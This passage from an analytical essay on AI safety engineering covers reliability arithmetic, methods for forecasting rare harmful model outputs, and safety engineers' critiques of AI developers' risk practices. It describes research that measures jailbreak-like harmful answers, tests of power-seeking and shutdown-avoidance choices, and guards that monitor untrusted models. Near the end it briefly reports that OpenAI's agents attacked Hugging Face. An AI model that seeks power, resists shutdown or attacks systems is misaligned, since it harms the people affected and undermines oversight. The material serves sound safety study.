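These are reasons to expect a heavy tail, but they don't establish how heavy it is. Public incident databases are poorly suited to measuring it, because a report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice seldom includes how much harm resulted. A company can sensibly plan for losses much larger than any it has seen, but quoting a tail exponent for AI harm in general would go too far, especially since fraud, accidents and loss of control probably have different exponents.

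### Nines of reliability

If large failures dominate the expected harm, a small change in how often they happen matters a great deal. Percentages hide such changes, because 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same. They are easier to see in nines of reliability, where these two systems have three and four:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of success and k is the number of nines. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer. Improving a self-driving car from 50% to 75% reliability only doubles the expected number of decisions before a mistake, from two to four. Improving it from 99% to 99.9% raises that number from 100 to 1,000.

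Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that adding nines to reliability "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns", because it can make civilisation's expected lifetime ten times longer. If the chance of a catastrophe falls from 1% a year to 0.1%, the expected wait for one rises from 100 years to 1,000. This calculation assumes a Poisson process, in which a catastrophe is equally likely in every year, and they acknowledge that this is simplistic.

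The result changes a lot under other assumptions.

| Danger | Before the extra nine | After it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year from AI, nothing else | 100 years expected | 1,000 years expected | Tenfold |
| 1% a year from AI and 0.1% from other causes | 91 years expected | 500 years expected | 5.5-fold |
| A single 10% danger from AI, then none | 90% chance of surviving | 99% chance of surviving | A tenth more expected future |

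In the second case, returns diminish steeply. Another tenfold cut in the risk from AI would raise the expected wait only from 500 years to about 900, because other causes would by then account for most of the risk. In the third case, the danger comes once, perhaps during a transition to much stronger AI. Removing nine-tenths of it would be a great achievement, but it would not multiply the expected future by ten.

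The yearly risk could also grow as models improve. If it doubled every ten years, cutting it to a tenth would delay any given level of risk by about 33 years. People could use that time to find a lasting solution, which the extra nine of reliability would not provide by itself. The argument for very high reliability holds without the tenfold figure, since a 9% better chance of avoiding extinction is already worth a lot.

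### How many successful tests are enough

Developers also need to know how many nines of reliability a system has. To be 95% confident that a model has six nines, meaning it fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about 3 million independent runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. The arithmetic is the same as for an AI agent's cheating rate.

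Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI developers. Regulators of passenger aircraft wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

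Testers tend to find the frequent bugs first, so finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate fell with each correction. They calculated that it would need about 17 corrections to be reliable enough for an aircraft, and that finding the last bug alone would take 42 years, even if testing ran 1,000 times faster than normal use.

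Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other information should conclude from a period without failures. If the failure rate is constant and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing:

Chance of running for a further time t without failing = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An AI agent that has worked for 1,000 hours without a serious failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To show that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours, testers would have to run it for a billion hours without a serious failure.

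Other evidence can raise these estimates, but often by less than people expect. If a method of building software has succeeded in all n attempts, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. A company whose training method had produced eight safe models could claim a 90% probability that the ninth would be safe, provided that it was like the others. To claim much more, the company would need to understand how the method works, and AI developers understand their methods less well than aircraft engineers understand theirs.

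In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need to run its driverless cars for 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

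Companies can learn about less serious crashes sooner because those crashes are more common. By January 2025 Waymo's driverless cars had covered 56.7 million miles, and the company's researchers reported significantly fewer crashes with injuries than they expected from human drivers. Drawing the same conclusion about deaths would take about five times that distance. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since, but each software update makes the older miles weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

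Language models are easier to test at scale than aircraft. If a task takes an agent one hour, 3,000 copies could finish 3 million tasks in six weeks, and short chatbot replies would take much less time. Cheap computing had a similar effect on other software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their original argument still held, but that simulation had made very long tests feasible for some systems. The main doubt then became the quality of the tests, including whether the program that checked the results could be trusted.

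This doubt is greater for AI, because a model may recognise the tests or the checker may overlook the most harmful answers. In either case, three million successful runs would be little evidence of what the model does in ordinary use. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, since at a billion queries a day it would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

Even comparing common outcomes can take more runs than is practical. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examines how to establish which action best helps an AI agent recover from a failure. In a simulated test, when the best action succeeded 6 percentage points more often than the next, 512 runs per action almost never gave enough evidence to certify it. Real differences are typically 5 to 10 points, so certification would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action.

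### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

A tester can learn more from each question by measuring how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 9,999 times may comply the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each of a few hundred questions and use the riskiest ones to predict what will happen with many more questions.

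Their method has three steps. They first calculate each question's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, then convert it to a score:

Score = −log(−log p)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores to show how the score rises as questions become rarer, and extend it to the worst question they would expect among, say, 100,000. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for many distributions.

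Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros falls by a third, from six to four. On a straight line of this kind, it falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in questions.

| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
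|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer that asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. The forecast would still indicate that a user could find a question that often produces one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of tests, the figure was 72%. An estimate that is too low is the worse mistake in a safety test. The method made this mistake 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

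The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the developer's standing instructions, for example by telling the model it was a health assistant, and forecast which misaligned choices the model would make across many more such instructions. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

A developer can use a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten to see that a problem is coming, but not to show that a model meets a strict limit. The forecasts also require later questions to resemble the earlier ones, so an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than forecast. The ten highest scores must already belong to the extreme part of the distribution, and a different sample could give a different line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000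 times as many questions as in the original test. A public chatbot may answer millions of times as many questions as its developer tests, and it is hard to check whether the line stays straight that far.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it quickly. But a model can express the same instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect answers from it, and correct for how much more likely the unsafe version was than the original to give each answer.

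For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers. If each was 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original, each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate for the original is 0.05 harmful answers in 500 attempts, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who made 500 attempts on the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

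This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary testing with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models. It can also miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

Angell and colleagues also showed that a model that refuses a harmful question once may still answer it on another attempt. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but it gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack.

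Both methods start with a behaviour that somebody has named and can recognise. They can give a rough probability for a known unknown, but not for a harm that nobody has identified.

### Practising for imagined disasters

Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to train and test models on unusual and extreme events, including ones that people find difficult. They suggest using artificial data with the same structure as real tail events, and simulated worlds in which random shocks permanently change the course of events. One objection is that an event in a benchmark can't be an unknown unknown, because someone had to think of it.

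The objection is correct that the people who write a benchmark must foresee the events in it, but those events can still be missing from the model's training. A researcher could train a model to manage a simulated power grid through storms, equipment faults and sudden changes in demand, then test it on a cyberattack. If models trained on more kinds of shock did better on the kind left out, they would have learned something general about coping with surprises. A good score on new examples of the same storms would be much weaker evidence of this, because the training already covered storms.

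In an encouraging case from aviation, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart in 1989, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without their normal controls. The designers had considered this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, with help from Dennis Fitch, an instructor travelling as a passenger, who had practised something similar in a simulator. The aircraft crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died, but 184 survived.

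Fitch had practised because of an earlier accident, so at least one person had imagined such an event. Still, nobody had written instructions for the emergency, and the crew handled it using their general knowledge of how aircraft fly. A model might do the same if its training taught it principles that still applied. It might also act confidently but wrongly, since a skill that works in every imagined disaster can depend on a feature that they all share and that an actual disaster may lack.

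Researchers can therefore use these benchmarks to compare models and reject fragile ones, but a high score doesn't show that a model would withstand black swans in general, because nobody knows how well the imagined events represent the ones nobody has imagined. Having separate teams write the training and test events would help, but both teams would still be limited to what people can imagine. In unfamiliar situations, a model that stops and asks for help may be safer than one trained to carry on, at least where stopping is safe.

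### Precaution and its costs

If tests can't rule out a rare disaster, people have to decide what to do without knowing its probability. Hendrycks gives an example in which a small error in the estimated probability changes the decision. A gamble pays $15 in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and costs $10,000 in the other one, so it gains about $5 per round on average. If the chance of losing is really 0.3%, it loses about $15 per round on average. A gambler would need about 1,000 wins in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of losing was below 0.3%, and would still not know whether the gamble was worth taking.

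Hendrycks concludes that people shouldn't wait for better evidence before investing in safety. When a few extreme events do most of the harm, most new observations are of ordinary events, from which people learn little about the extreme ones. Governments that put off buying protective equipment until COVID-19 arrived had to compete with everyone else for it. This argument is strongest against passive waiting. Spending time before a release on research such as that of Jones and colleagues is different, because it can provide information about rare events before they happen.

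A safety margin is another form of precaution. A civil engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load, which also protects it against some loads that nobody predicted. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this works because a bridge responds gradually to an identifiable stress, whereas software can fail on one combination of inputs and work on all similar ones. An AI developer can still leave a margin outside the model, for instance by capping what an agent may spend at a tenth of what the company can afford to lose.

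Another option is to train agents to prefer actions that people can reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this because an irreversible action can destroy something whose value only becomes clear later. For example, an agent might archive a file instead of deleting it, which protects the file's owner even if the agent has misunderstood the task in a way no one anticipated.

The main objection to precaution is that fear of unknown catastrophes can justify anything. Suppose someone claims that a new chatbot has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, which seems enough to forbid it. But nobody can prove that the chance is smaller, and someone could make the same claim about a new search engine. Somebody else could claim that the chatbot has an equal chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, in which case the expected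 loss from forbidding it would also be 8,000 lives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related argument against strong versions of the precautionary principle. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both acting and not acting.

It is also hard to learn whether a precaution was worthwhile. Hendrycks describes a "preparedness paradox", in which successful precautions look unnecessary because the disaster never comes. This is a fair warning against cutting a safety budget after a year without a disaster. But a year without a disaster can also follow useless precautions, so it doesn't show whether a company's precautions worked.

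The objection defeats any rule that forbids whatever might conceivably end in catastrophe, but it is much weaker against precautions that have small downsides and work for many causes. After the 1987 crash, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall steeply. In March 2020, they paused trading four times during a panic over the pandemic, and the downside was a short interruption each time. The people who introduced them did not need to foresee a pandemic, because circuit breakers respond to steep price falls whatever the cause.

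A company can apply the same reasoning without inventing a probability for an unknown disaster. It can ask how many people a system could affect before someone notices a problem, and whether anyone could then undo the damage. A model that sorts one hospital's appointments needs a backup and a short trial. An agent that runs a country's power grid needs much more, including a way to run the grid without it.

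These questions don't settle every case, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital waits a year to use a model that finds cancers earlier, some patients may die who would have lived. The hospital could start by having a doctor check every result, which would give patients much of the benefit while limiting the damage from unforeseen failures. A developer that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download can't restrict its use in this way afterwards, so it has to run cautious trials first.

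## What safety engineers object to, and the replies

Aircraft, railway and reactor engineers were limiting rare disasters long before AI developers borrowed their vocabulary, and several of them object to how AI developers use it. AI researchers concede part of the criticism. The 2021 agenda predicted that older safety methods would need to change for machine learning, and Hendrycks warns in his textbook against simply copying protocols from other industries. But the engineers also dispute what "safety" means and who decides how much risk is acceptable.

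### Whether alignment is a kind of safety

The most detailed critique is the 2023 report in which Khlaaf proposed operational design domains for AI. Khlaaf is a safety engineer who wrote a hazard analysis of code-writing language models with several OpenAI researchers in 2022.

In engineering, a requirement describes what a system should do to meet people's needs. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment, even when it does exactly what its designers wanted. For a self-driving car, a requirement might be to take passengers where they ask to go, while a safety requirement might be to keep far enough from the car in front to stop in time. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes it as a requirement because values are a form of human need.

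A system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. For example, the kidney formula that delayed transplants for Black patients worked as its designers intended. Khlaaf argues that developers who equate alignment with safety "abdicate safety", because they treat a system as safe if it does what they meant it to do.

An alignment researcher can answer that human values include not harming bystanders, so a model that helped its user by poisoning a river would be misaligned. Khlaaf anticipates this answer and replies that a complex system built with good intentions can still cause harm that nobody foresaw, so somebody has to assess the risks. Hendrycks and colleagues hold much the same view, which is partly why they made alignment only one of four areas. Khlaaf's argument refutes the idea that an aligned model needs no other safeguards, but the 2021 agenda doesn't depend on that idea.

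Calling alignment a requirement doesn't make it less important either. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out eight steps for developing a critical system such as an autopilot, from describing its surroundings to arguing that the finished product is safe. They report that accidents involving modern aircraft came from safety requirements that did not cover every hazard, and that none came from a failure to check the software against those requirements. Boeing's requirements for the 737 MAX, for example, did not cover the failure of a single sensor.

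If AI is similar, much of the danger lies in asking a system for the wrong thing, which is what alignment researchers study. But aircraft engineers check their requirements against a list of hazards in a known environment, and alignment researchers rarely have such a list or know the environment. This is the more useful part of Khlaaf's complaint.

### Random faults and design faults

Khlaaf also objects to AI developers' use of FMEA and similar methods from hardware engineering. Engineers can't predict exactly when a bearing will wear out, but they know how long such bearings last on average and can calculate how often a motor will stop. Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present in every copy from the start, causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, and goes away only when someone changes the design. Machine learning adds a difficulty because the developer designs the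 learning process but not what the model learns from it.

Khlaaf concludes that measuring random failures is infeasible for software and doesn't help find the design problems behind them. The claim of infeasibility goes too far. The inputs that trigger software failures arrive more or less at random, so the failures have a rate, and Littlewood and Strigini based their calculations on such rates.

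But the rate depends on the inputs as much as on the software. The clinic's fragile dosing model was wrong in 40% of cases with an unfamiliar unit, but on only 2% of all prescriptions. If the laboratory switched entirely to the unfamiliar unit, the error rate would jump to 40%, although the model had not changed. An analyst who had entered 2% in an FMEA table would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 20.

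FMEA can still be useful as a set of questions. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could add structure to existing assessments, which were disjointed and inconsistent, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. First reactions can't show whether a method finds more hazards, so the interviews support trying FMEA more than relying on it.

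In the 2023 report, Khlaaf still accepts FMEA for individual components within a wider assessment. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, list it among the established activities that belong in a safety case.

For software, Khlaaf prefers an approach engineers call production excellence, in which developers must use more rigorous methods when a failure would be more dangerous. These methods include automated code analysis and mathematical proof. However, Khlaaf acknowledges that many of them don't work on machine learning models and that researchers have yet to develop equivalents. Khlaaf's warning about FMEA is sound, but AI developers still lack a full replacement for it.

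### Assessing a model without a stated use

Khlaaf argues for operational design domains because, without a stated use, nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model. Developers reply that they release such models for open-ended use, so an assessor who waits for a complete list of uses will assess nothing before release.

Some dangers also depend less on a model's stated use than on what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two engineers on the critics' side, grant this in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They write that harm may come from a system's capabilities rather than from any failure, and give the example of a malicious user who learns how to make a biological weapon. Labelling the model "for office work" would not stop that user.

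Ziosi and colleagues likewise argue that assessors have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and find that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Ordinary risk management can therefore look beyond the intended use, but this becomes a problem when there are too many possible uses to examine.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to reduce the problem. The first five of their eight steps depend on knowing where a system will operate, so a company that builds a medical product on a general model must carry them out itself. The model's developer can still work through representative uses in detail to learn whether its assessment methods are good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise governments and AI companies for concentrating on worst cases without explaining how they chose them. Small harms can also become intolerable when a service repeats them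 on a vast scale.

However, examining only representative uses can miss much of the risk. Suppose a developer examines the ten most common uses of its model, which make up 90% of all use. If the remaining uses are on average 20 times as risky, they account for 69% of the total risk.

Nuclear engineers cannot plan for every possible event, so they choose a "design basis", such as the largest credible tsunami, and build the plant to withstand it. An AI developer could similarly specify the most skilled attacker its safeguards must resist. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that so many kinds of event are possible with AI that a set of worst cases may not cover them. The worst credible event is hard to choose even for a single hazard. The wave that disabled the generators at Fukushima was more than twice as high as the one in the plant's design basis.

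### The people and institutions around a model

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe argues that technical choices about a model can't make it safe, because safety depends on the people, organisations and rules around it. Dobbe and Deborah Raji had made a similar case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), a response to the 2016 list that the 2021 agenda was also meant to revise.

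Their example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 crimes a year, but police send 60% of their patrols to the first district and record 600 crimes there and 400 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts the same split for the next year, so the police again send 60% of their patrols to the first district and again record 600 crimes there. The prediction looks perfect, and testing the model against the records would not reveal that the two districts have the same amount of crime. An analyst would have to study how the police collect their data and use the predictions.

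Dobbe recommends describing such a system as a controller that must meet four conditions, and applies those conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and an automated risk classification system played a part. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

| Condition | What the controller needs | What went wrong in the benefits case |
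|---|---|---|
| Goal | Aims that include limits on harm | The system had no safeguards |
| Action | A way to affect the process | The system influenced decisions about families |
| Observability | Good information about the process | Some of its inputs were illegitimate |
| Model | A picture of how the process works | It took no account of what a false accusation does to a family |

The action condition was met, which made it dangerous that the other three failed. Dobbe's remedy includes a proper way for families to challenge a decision, which no software change could provide.

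The 2021 agenda has an answer in principle, since systemic safety deals with a model's surroundings. But the research problems it lists there are machine learning for cyberdefence and better forecasts for leaders, and neither would have helped a Dutch family to appeal. Dobbe's criticism is fair on this point, because the proposed research doesn't cover courts, police or benefits offices, even though the heading is broad enough to include them.

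Work on models alone still has value. Bloomfield and Rushby note that American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself, because the software's safety depends on its role in a particular aircraft. Engineers still expect software developers to follow good practices, just as they expect good metal from a supplier who doesn't know which part it will become. Research that makes a model more robust or honest in general similarly provides a better component, but whoever builds the product still has to show that it is safe.

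### Borrowed words and accepted risk

Khlaaf and West, both at the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing well-defined engineering terms with looser ones that make risky systems look acceptable. Their main concern is military use.

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Somebody must first decide what level of risk is acceptable. Safety engineers object that Google DeepMind's framework instead describes a safety case as a basis for setting a target for a model's robustness. The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In computer security, it tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, while in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. A military official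 who hears that a model has a safety case and has been red-teamed might think the model has met the older standards.

Their second concern is who sets the acceptable level of risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave public institutions to decide how much to accept. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and that they use a supposed arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify accepting more risk.

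The best evidence on this is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the commitments in 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

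| Area | Median | Highest score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability it would tolerate. None of the companies described an adequate process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice about it. The companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified.

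Nor did any company set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse could fail, such as 1% of attacks. Standards for industrial safety systems define four levels of reliability. At the highest level, a safety function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A 1% limit would reach only the second-lowest level. In Gray Swan's tests, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, which would put its safeguards at the lowest level. The comparison is loose because attackers can keep rewording a request to get past an AI's safeguards, while a relief valve faces no such attacks, but this difference is a reason for stricter limits on AI.

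The study supports Khlaaf and West's claim that companies have left acceptable risk vague and reserved the decision about it for themselves. It also provides some evidence that competition could loosen standards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allowed them to consider competitors' practices. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

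Safety engineering has relative standards too. Ziosi and colleagues mention a rule in European transport that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. But an established railway has a long safety record, while a rival's new AI model has almost none.

The scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. They work for SaferAI, which helped to write one of the 12 policies, and they based their criteria on a framework that some of them had written. The rankings also depend on the assessors' choices. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study (21% to 20%) but well behind it in another assessment, AI Lab Watch (5% to 20%). Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored. The low scores partly reflect how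 new the field is, but the combined score of 54% suggests that companies could have committed to much more.

Khlaaf and West's claim about extinction is less convincing. Some companies do argue that they must build powerful AI before a rival does, but many people who worry about extinction want developers to slow down or stop. The goal in Hendrycks's textbook is a less than 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century. For any one person, that means a risk of about 1 in a million per year, which matches the level British nuclear regulators call "broadly acceptable".

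Such a goal may still be too lax, because extinction would kill everybody at once. Risk analysts treat the risk to one person separately from the risk of an event that kills many, and people may tolerate the second much less. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, tentatively suggest that existential risks might call for a failure rate of about one in a trillion. If that is a rate per hour, it comes to roughly 1 in a million per century, which is about 100 times as strict as the textbook's goal. Engineers could therefore reasonably object that the textbook's goal is too lax, but not that the textbook uses extinction as an excuse for lower standards.

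### Why passing tests isn't enough

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and have written about assurance for AI since the 1980s. Their main objection is that AI developers rely too heavily on test results. A test might show that a model refused 10,000 harmful requests, but customers need to know that it will refuse the next one. Test results alone don't establish this. For ordinary critical software, developers also rely on an understanding of how the software works.

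This understanding greatly changes the estimated chance of failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a serious failure has only about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, if there is no other evidence. If engineers have examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous fault, that chance is at least 95%, because a system without such faults won't fail seriously.

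Bloomfield and Rushby show how the aircraft industry can therefore reach failure rates that testing alone could never establish. A small fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year of service. With strong prior confidence in the design, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that first year, and each year of safe flying then helps justify the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early passengers to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but argue that the risk is acceptable from the start. Koopman agrees that the method is sound if the confidence in the design is justified.

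Engineers lack that confidence in AI models because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough. The US National Academies set out a research agenda for machine learning in safety-critical applications in 2025, but such research may take years. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that, for now, engineers should treat a model as an untrusted part and put simpler, well-understood "guards" around it. Similarly, operators can tell whether a nuclear reactor is within safe limits from a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything inside the core. Bloomfield and Rushby call it "the fox guarding the henhouse" when a company instead tries to reduce a model's dangers by training the same model further.

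Some practitioners already work this way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with engineers in several industries. One, who worked on driver assistance, had a target of one failure in 100 million hours, which a single car would need more than 11,000 years of testing to demonstrate. Another, in telecoms, wanted separate AI systems to generate the code and the guardrails, for the same reason that companies don't let programmers be the only ones to test their own work. A third advised others to "box it in and prove it". These are individual opinions, and separate AI systems may be less independent than the telecoms engineer hoped, because language models from different companies missed many of the same dangerous actions in Yang's experiment.

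A guard works best when a few simple measurements can detect the danger. A guard that recognises the early stages of a plan to make a weapon, or a lie about why an agent changed some code, is much harder to build. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that checking a language model's output will probably require more AI. That would make their proposal similar to the work AI safety researchers already do on monitoring models they don't trust, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

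Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless want developers to stop trying to align opaque models, which they consider intractable. They argue that training can't remove every harmful response because a model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare. This is a good reason to expect alignment to remain imperfect, but not to abandon it. If a model attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year and a guard stops 99% of them, 10 get through. If training cuts the attempts to 100, only 1 gets through, as long as the remaining attempts aren't harder to catch.

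They also think the existential threat is remote and that attention to it is a distraction that serves the AI industry. They published this in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't show that an AI takeover is close, but it makes harm from agents acting without a malicious user hard to dismiss as remote.

### How much of the older practice carries over

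Ziosi and colleagues looked for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management and sorted them by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because established methods don't fit advanced AI, and some because organisations don't apply methods that people already agree on. For the first two stages, planning and identifying risks, they list 15 problems. They attribute eight to methods that don't fit, six to organisations not applying agreed methods, and one to scientific disagreement.

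These figures support both sides. AI researchers are right that they can't simply adopt existing standards. It is hard to decide where a system begins and ends when one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product, and objectives set at the start may be out of date a few months later. But almost as many of the problems come from neglect, which developers can't blame on the novelty of the technology.

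It is also hard to estimate how well many AI safeguards work, because they are only a few years old. An analyst who enters "90% effective" in a risk assessment usually has little evidence of how the safeguard performs in real use, whereas a chemical engineer choosing a relief valve can consult decades of records about how often such valves stick.

The count is a rough guide, because the paper's 29 authors chose which problems to list and how to divide them, and did not claim the list was complete. Two of them also worked on the scoring of company policies, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

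### Disagreements among the engineers

The engineers don't offer AI developers a single alternative, and they disagree on some basic points.

| Question | One answer | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should safety targets be probabilities? | Yes, for Khlaaf and West and Bloomfield and Rushby | Dobbe prefers limits on what the system may do |
| Can human performance set the standard? | Bloomfield and Rushby start from human drivers and ask for much better | Khlaaf and West reject it, because AI fails in different ways |
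| Are a model's abilities a hazard in themselves? | Sometimes, for Bloomfield and Rushby | Khlaaf and West consider many such claims speculative |

They also disagree about how to define "safety". Khlaaf criticises Raji and Dobbe, as well as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), for defining it as the prevention of failures due to accidents. Khlaaf would start from hazards, because the connection between a particular failure and an accident is often unclear. Dobbe's later work also starts from hazards, so this difference has narrowed.

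The two positions lead to different decisions about human performance as a benchmark. Bloomfield and Rushby think that self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, because the public is less forgiving of machines. That target is demanding, but a regulator can check it against accident records. Khlaaf and West worry that companies will settle for matching the average person, and that this would hide new kinds of failure. A car that never drives drunk but sometimes fails to see a lorry could be as safe overall as the average driver, yet endanger people who would have been safe with a human driver.

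The dispute over probability matters most in practice. Dobbe objects that a single low number can hide specific dangers that designers could have removed. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. American investigators found that the system was not designed to recognise crossing traffic and let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. An estimate of deaths per million miles would not have revealed either weakness. Tesla could have reduced the danger by restricting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic, but a regulator would still have needed an estimate of the remaining risk to decide whether to allow it there.
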